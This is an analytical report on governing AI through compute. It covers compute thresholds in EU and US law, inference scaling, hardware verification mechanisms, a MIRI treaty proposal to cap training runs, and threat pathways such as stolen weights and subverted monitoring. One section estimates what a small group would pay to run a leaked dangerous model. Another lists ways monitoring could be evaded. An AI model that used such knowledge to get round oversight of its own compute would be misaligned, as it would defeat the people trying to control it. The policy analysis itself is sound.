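The AI market of 2026 gives Ding's theory some support. Coding was among the fastest-growing uses, and OpenAI gave up Sora in favor of coding and business products. Software companies employ many people who can judge and correct a model's work, so they should adopt AI early if Ding is right. But they would also adopt it early if models were better at coding than at other work, and the growth in token use does not distinguish between the two explanations.

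Horowitz's distinction between small and large changes also applies to companies' use of AI. The head of the software company Retool said he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because of the outages. Switching suppliers requires little reorganisation. Redesigning a company's work around agents should take much longer, because it may require new jobs and new checks, and some managers may lose status.

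Futurum's survey covers companies that already use the models, so it does not measure that difficulty. A company that had not worked out what to do with AI would never reach a usage limit. The survey's figures suggest that capacity, or its price, was limiting many existing users. If chips become plentiful and use outside software still grows slowly, that would be good evidence that skills and organisation have become the limiting factor. Testing Ding's theory would take longer, because it predicts that the full gains will take decades to appear.

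### Mass use and a single misuser

Hardly any of these limits would stop one determined group that had the weights of a dangerous model. If the model were as easy to run as DeepSeek-R1, a single server would cost the group about $15,000 a month and produce 23 million tokens a day, or roughly 17 million words. The group would pay 80 times as much per token as a large provider, but this would matter little if its task needed only a few million tokens.

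Organisational change is also easier for a small new group, which has no established way of working to protect. It needs a few capable people, whereas an economy needs engineers in every industry. Secrecy may still hinder the group, as it did biological weapons programmes. If its plan involves laboratory work, the group also needs practical skills that a model may not be able to supply.

Some kinds of misuse would need thousands of copies of a model working at once. Running that many would take something like the 96-chip system, which costs $4 million to $13 million, and people who know how to operate it. Few individuals could manage this, but a government or a rich criminal organisation could.

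The most important limit on a small group's use of an AI model is access to it. A company that keeps the model's weights secret can refuse a customer or close an account, though it first has to notice the misuse. If someone steals or publishes the weights, that limit disappears, and the group can use the model without paying to train one.

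## Can governments build AI rules and treaties on limits to compute?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so many proposals for governing AI focus on the chips developers need to train a model. Governments can use training compute to decide which developers must report to them, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that do this. A treaty capping training compute would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find most of the world's AI chips and check how they were being used, and some of the tools for this do not exist yet. Both approaches become less effective as developers learn to do more with less training compute.

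### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can easily copy published data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object with a limited capacity. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is therefore the easiest of the three to govern. They identify four useful properties. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning their holders can stop others from using them. Computing power is quantifiable, and a few companies dominate the supply chain.

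Large projects have become easier to detect since that paper appeared. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using as much power as 19 100-megawatt data centres. Smaller projects are still hard to detect. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as 120 American homes use. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100 chips in the world.

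The evidence is mixed on whether governments can deny access to compute. Moonshot's cancelled lease in Indonesia suggests that a government can cut off customers who rent chips. The smuggling cases suggest that chips are harder to control after they are sold.

Inspectors can easily count the chips in a data centre they are allowed to enter. Without that access, estimates can be very uncertain. For example, estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

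The AI chip supply chain is still highly concentrated, especially in lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. But even Huawei's expected output for 2026, a small fraction of Nvidia's, would be enough on paper for six simultaneous 100-day training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP each. A country's small share of world production would therefore do little to reassure a treaty partner worried about a single secret project.

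### Using compute to see, allocate and enforce

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways for governments to use compute. They can gain visibility into who is developing powerful AI, for instance through reports from cloud companies or an international register of chips. They can change how compute is allocated, by subsidising beneficial projects or slowing the overall pace of development. They can also enforce rules, for instance by requiring chips that cannot form large clusters or that need several parties' permission for a risky training run. The paper's contributors disagree about which measures would be desirable.

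Mistakes matter less when a government uses compute only for visibility. Asking for a report on a harmless model takes some of the developer's time, whereas blocking the model deprives the public of any benefits it would have provided. Export controls already use compute for allocation and enforcement by denying chips to particular countries, while domestic AI laws mainly use it for visibility.

### Compute thresholds in current law

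The table shows the main thresholds. The costs assume H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Training compute | Where it applies | What it triggers | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Union | A sign that the model is general-purpose, which brings basic duties | $140,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | European Union | A presumption of systemic risk, which brings duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | $14 million |
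| 10^26 FLOP | California, and New York from January 2027 | Disclosures and incident reports, plus published safety frameworks for large developers | $140 million |

The lowest figure comes from guidelines and is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a model below it may still qualify, and one above it may not.

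The presumption at 10^25 FLOP is part of the EU AI Act. Under *Article 51*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, but the act contains no formula for the change.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). In March 2026, the state rewrote the law to follow California's closely (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework and keeping to it, fall on "large frontier developers" (Davis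 Polk, *New York joins California*). The law now identifies these developers by revenue instead of compute (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). This spares small companies an expensive obligation, but it also exempts small companies with powerful models from the heaviest duties.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which lasted until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari points out that the order and the EU act both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

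Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Regulators may not have enough staff to examine them all.

### Does training compute predict risk?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that these thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. Hooker cites Aya 23 8B as evidence that size is a poor guide, since it easily outperforms BLOOM with only 4.5 per cent of the parameters.

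That comparison is weaker than it looks, because BLOOM is much older and parameters are not the same as training compute. It shows that better methods can make up for size over time, but in any given year, a developer using the best methods can still usually train a better model with more compute. DeepSeek-R1 supports Hooker's case better. It took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than half the EU threshold, yet performed nearly as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

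Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's training errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk, but each link is imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors in the links were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or only about 0.5.

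They reply to Hooker that a threshold should only be a first filter that selects models for closer examination. That examination, which includes tests of what the model can do, should then determine which safety measures the developer must take. Compute suits the first step because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

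A filter can be useful even when it is inaccurate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a threshold selects 100 models, including 16 of the dangerous ones. Regulators could find most of the dangerous models by examining only a tenth of the total. A ban on every model above the threshold would block 84 harmless models and still miss four dangerous ones. Hooker's criticism is therefore more damaging to a ban than to a reporting rule. A reporting rule still needs some way to catch the four dangerous models below the threshold, such as the Commission's power to designate individual models.

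Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time is also unclear. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2024 needs only about 10^24 in 2026, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The case for raising it is that more small developers cross any fixed threshold as compute gets cheaper. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of each year's models and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would rise with the leading developers' models and miss older capabilities as they spread, even if they were still dangerous.

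### Computation after training

None of these thresholds counts the computation a model uses after training. Reasoning models can give better answers if they run for longer, so a model trained below a threshold might perform as well as one trained above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute. It cites test results that kept improving as inference compute rose 10,000-fold. But it says a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute without much more research.

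If an ordinary answer takes 10^15 FLOP, one that uses 10,000 times as much takes 10^19 FLOP, or about seven hours on one H100, and costs about $14. A million such answers would cost $14 million, as much as a training run at the EU threshold. Using this much compute per answer is therefore affordable for someone with a few hard problems but expensive for a service with millions of customers. This is a problem for regulators because a small group planning serious harm may need to solve only a few hard problems.

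Governments could include inference in a threshold, but the threshold would then depend on how each customer used the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that training thresholds help identify models but cannot govern what happens after training. The paper assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen build on technology companies already use commercially, but none would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Monitoring inference is also more intrusive than monitoring training, because it can involve individual customers' questions.

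### What inspectors could verify

Ansari's earlier paper rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to working. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when customers were not trying to disguise it. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing facility, but they cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from other uses, such as a climate simulation.

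The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a secure meter inside each chip that counts its operations. H100 chips already have counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and they would be weak protection against a hostile owner. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another 4 years to get them into enough chips. If work began at the end of 2026, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China might be making 7 nm chips on its own lithography machines, in which case an agreement among today's suppliers would no longer cover all the important factories.

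Developers or governments might evade any of these checks. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering, since tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. Nuclear safeguards work on the same principle.

### A treaty to cap training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose much stricter limits on compute. MIRI, an American research organisation, regards superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every intellectual task) as a likely cause of human extinction. The proposed treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that it was safe.

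The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban's threshold would be a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and it would prohibit a training run as large as DeepSeek-V3's. People could still use existing models.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single unmonitored cluster could not quickly break the ban. But it could reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so the rule on medium-sized runs would depend partly on owners' honesty.

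Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which governments would register new chips as they left the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, electricity data, intelligence and inspections. They reject a voluntary register because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored facilities. The two countries would lead the treaty's governing council and use export controls and sanctions against states that refused to join. If those failed, members could take further steps to disrupt a project, but Scher and colleagues don't specify a limit on these steps.

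The treaty also restricts research, because efficiency gains would weaken a compute cap over time. Sixteen H100 chips can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, 1/2,500 of the compute in a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the same chips could match that run's result in about seven years, or in about two if it improved 60-fold a year. The research limits would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

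Research is harder to inspect than a data centre, because many useful experiments use too few chips for inspectors to detect them reliably. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, automated reviews of code, and auditors stationed permanently inside AI companies. Several have precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice, although no state has asked for one.

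The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher suggests that tens of thousands have the relevant skills and guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level, a figure he calls speculative. This estimate is for human researchers, but AI systems that could do the research themselves would be much easier to hide.

### Chips compared with uranium

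Supporters of compute controls often compare AI chips with enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues instead compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Data centres and enrichment plants both need expensive equipment that few companies make, and inspectors could track that equipment from the factory to its final site. Some stages of chip production have only one supplier, while the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

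The analogy fails in ways that matter for inspection.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | Roughly constant for a given bomb design | Falls every year for a given capability |
| Detection | Gives off radiation | Gives off no comparable signal |
| Record of past use | Inspectors can measure what remains | A chip looks the same whatever it has computed |
| Making more | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy the model |

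Nuclear inspectors can check for missing uranium by comparing a site's stock with its records, but this method doesn't work for computing power, which cannot be stored. Inspectors who count chips still need reliable logs or continuous monitoring to know what the chips computed.

An even more important difference is that a trained model can be copied. Someone who steals its weights gets the result of the whole training run, while someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material. A treaty on chips would therefore have to work before anyone trained a dangerous model, whereas controls on fissile material remain useful after a state has built its first bomb.

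Sastry and colleagues also note that nuclear controls developed over decades, largely in response to crises. They partly credit those controls for the small number of nuclear states and the absence of nuclear terrorism. But many states that could have made fissile material did not want a bomb, and far more companies and governments want advanced AI. A treaty on AI chips would therefore have to restrain more actors than nuclear controls have.

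### Is the window closing?

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, also of MIRI, asks how governments could lose the ability to run such a treaty. He identifies fifteen pathways in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of monitoring |
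| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and heavier use of inference | Training across separate sites; failure of research limits | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate by itself | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

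Five of the fifteen are almost impossible to reverse, and three of these concern dangerous models. Training such a model takes so many chips that governments can hope to find them. Once the model exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. If the model could do AI research, people could also use it to develop better methods without another large training run. Barnett concludes that preventing the training would be far easier than containing the model afterwards.

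There is good evidence for the gap between training and running a model, the yearly gains in efficiency, and the ease of copying weights. But the reversibility ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he does not explain how he assigned them. The claim that a catastrophically dangerous model could appear soon is a forecast.

Barnett also defines a dangerous model very broadly, to include any model that can substantially help to develop a catastrophically harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Anthropic's engineers say that Claude already speeds up their work. If today's models turn out to be a step towards a catastrophic one, part of the window has already closed by this definition. Otherwise, Barnett needs a way to tell which models count, and he acknowledges that nobody can yet measure this or identify a point of no return in advance.

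Barnett sees that uncertainty as a reason to act early. He wants governments to track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop monitoring hardware, require AI companies to report new capabilities, and start exchanging information with rivals. He argues that these steps would cost relatively little and would not commit anyone to a halt.

Some of Barnett's proposals could conflict with current policy. He would limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent, which keeps chips in a few large data centres. But Chinese companies got around American export controls by renting chips, so cloud companies would have to check who their customers were. The controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which could eventually reduce the supply-chain concentration that Barnett wants to preserve. He says much of this monitoring is unnecessary for governments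 that would be satisfied with legal liability or company reports.

### Concentrated power and privacy

Controls on compute could give a few officials great power over an important technology. A government could deny chips to its critics or favour particular companies. To reduce this risk, Sastry and colleagues recommend limits written into law, review by courts, public reports and reassessment of the controls at least once a year. These safeguards depend on the strength of courts and legislatures, so they would offer less protection in an authoritarian state.

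Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse. They expect that a private company would then build superintelligence, which could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This reply applies only if people can control a superintelligence, but their main argument for the treaty is that people probably could not. The reply also does little to reassure countries that would have to accept limits set by the United States and China.

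The threat to privacy depends on what inspectors examine. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule covering only those chips would exempt almost everyone's computers. Checking the identity of customers who rent thousands of chips would also affect few people.

Research limits would intrude much more. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, undercover operations and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He says some of the measures may prove undesirable on closer inspection. If governments rejected the most intrusive ones, they would be less sure that others were obeying the research limits, and the compute cap would probably become ineffective sooner.

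### Lost benefits

A long halt would also delay any benefits more capable models might bring to medicine, science and the economy. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, arguing that people could keep using current models and building specialised ones, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the loss. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

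The survey shows that many researchers are worried, but there are no past cases from which to calculate how large the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and thinks a halt would remove most of it has a strong reason to accept the treaty. Someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent, or who expects secret projects to go on anyway, might reasonably prefer reporting rules that let development continue.

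### Would states agree?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept their treaty. An American pause alone would achieve little, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They expect other governments to join once leaders understand the danger, and they propose starting with easier steps such as exchanging information.

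Arms control partly supports this hope. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But those treaties limited weapons that both sides already had in large numbers, so a small violation would not have changed the balance between them. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive might fear losing everything to a single hidden project, and would therefore demand much stricter inspections. It might also refuse to open its own military data centres.

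Barnett classifies a government's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, because it can change its mind after a crisis or a change of leader. Governments could then act much faster if they already knew where the chips were. Tracking chips also helps enforce export controls, so a government that opposes any halt to AI development may still have reason to track them.
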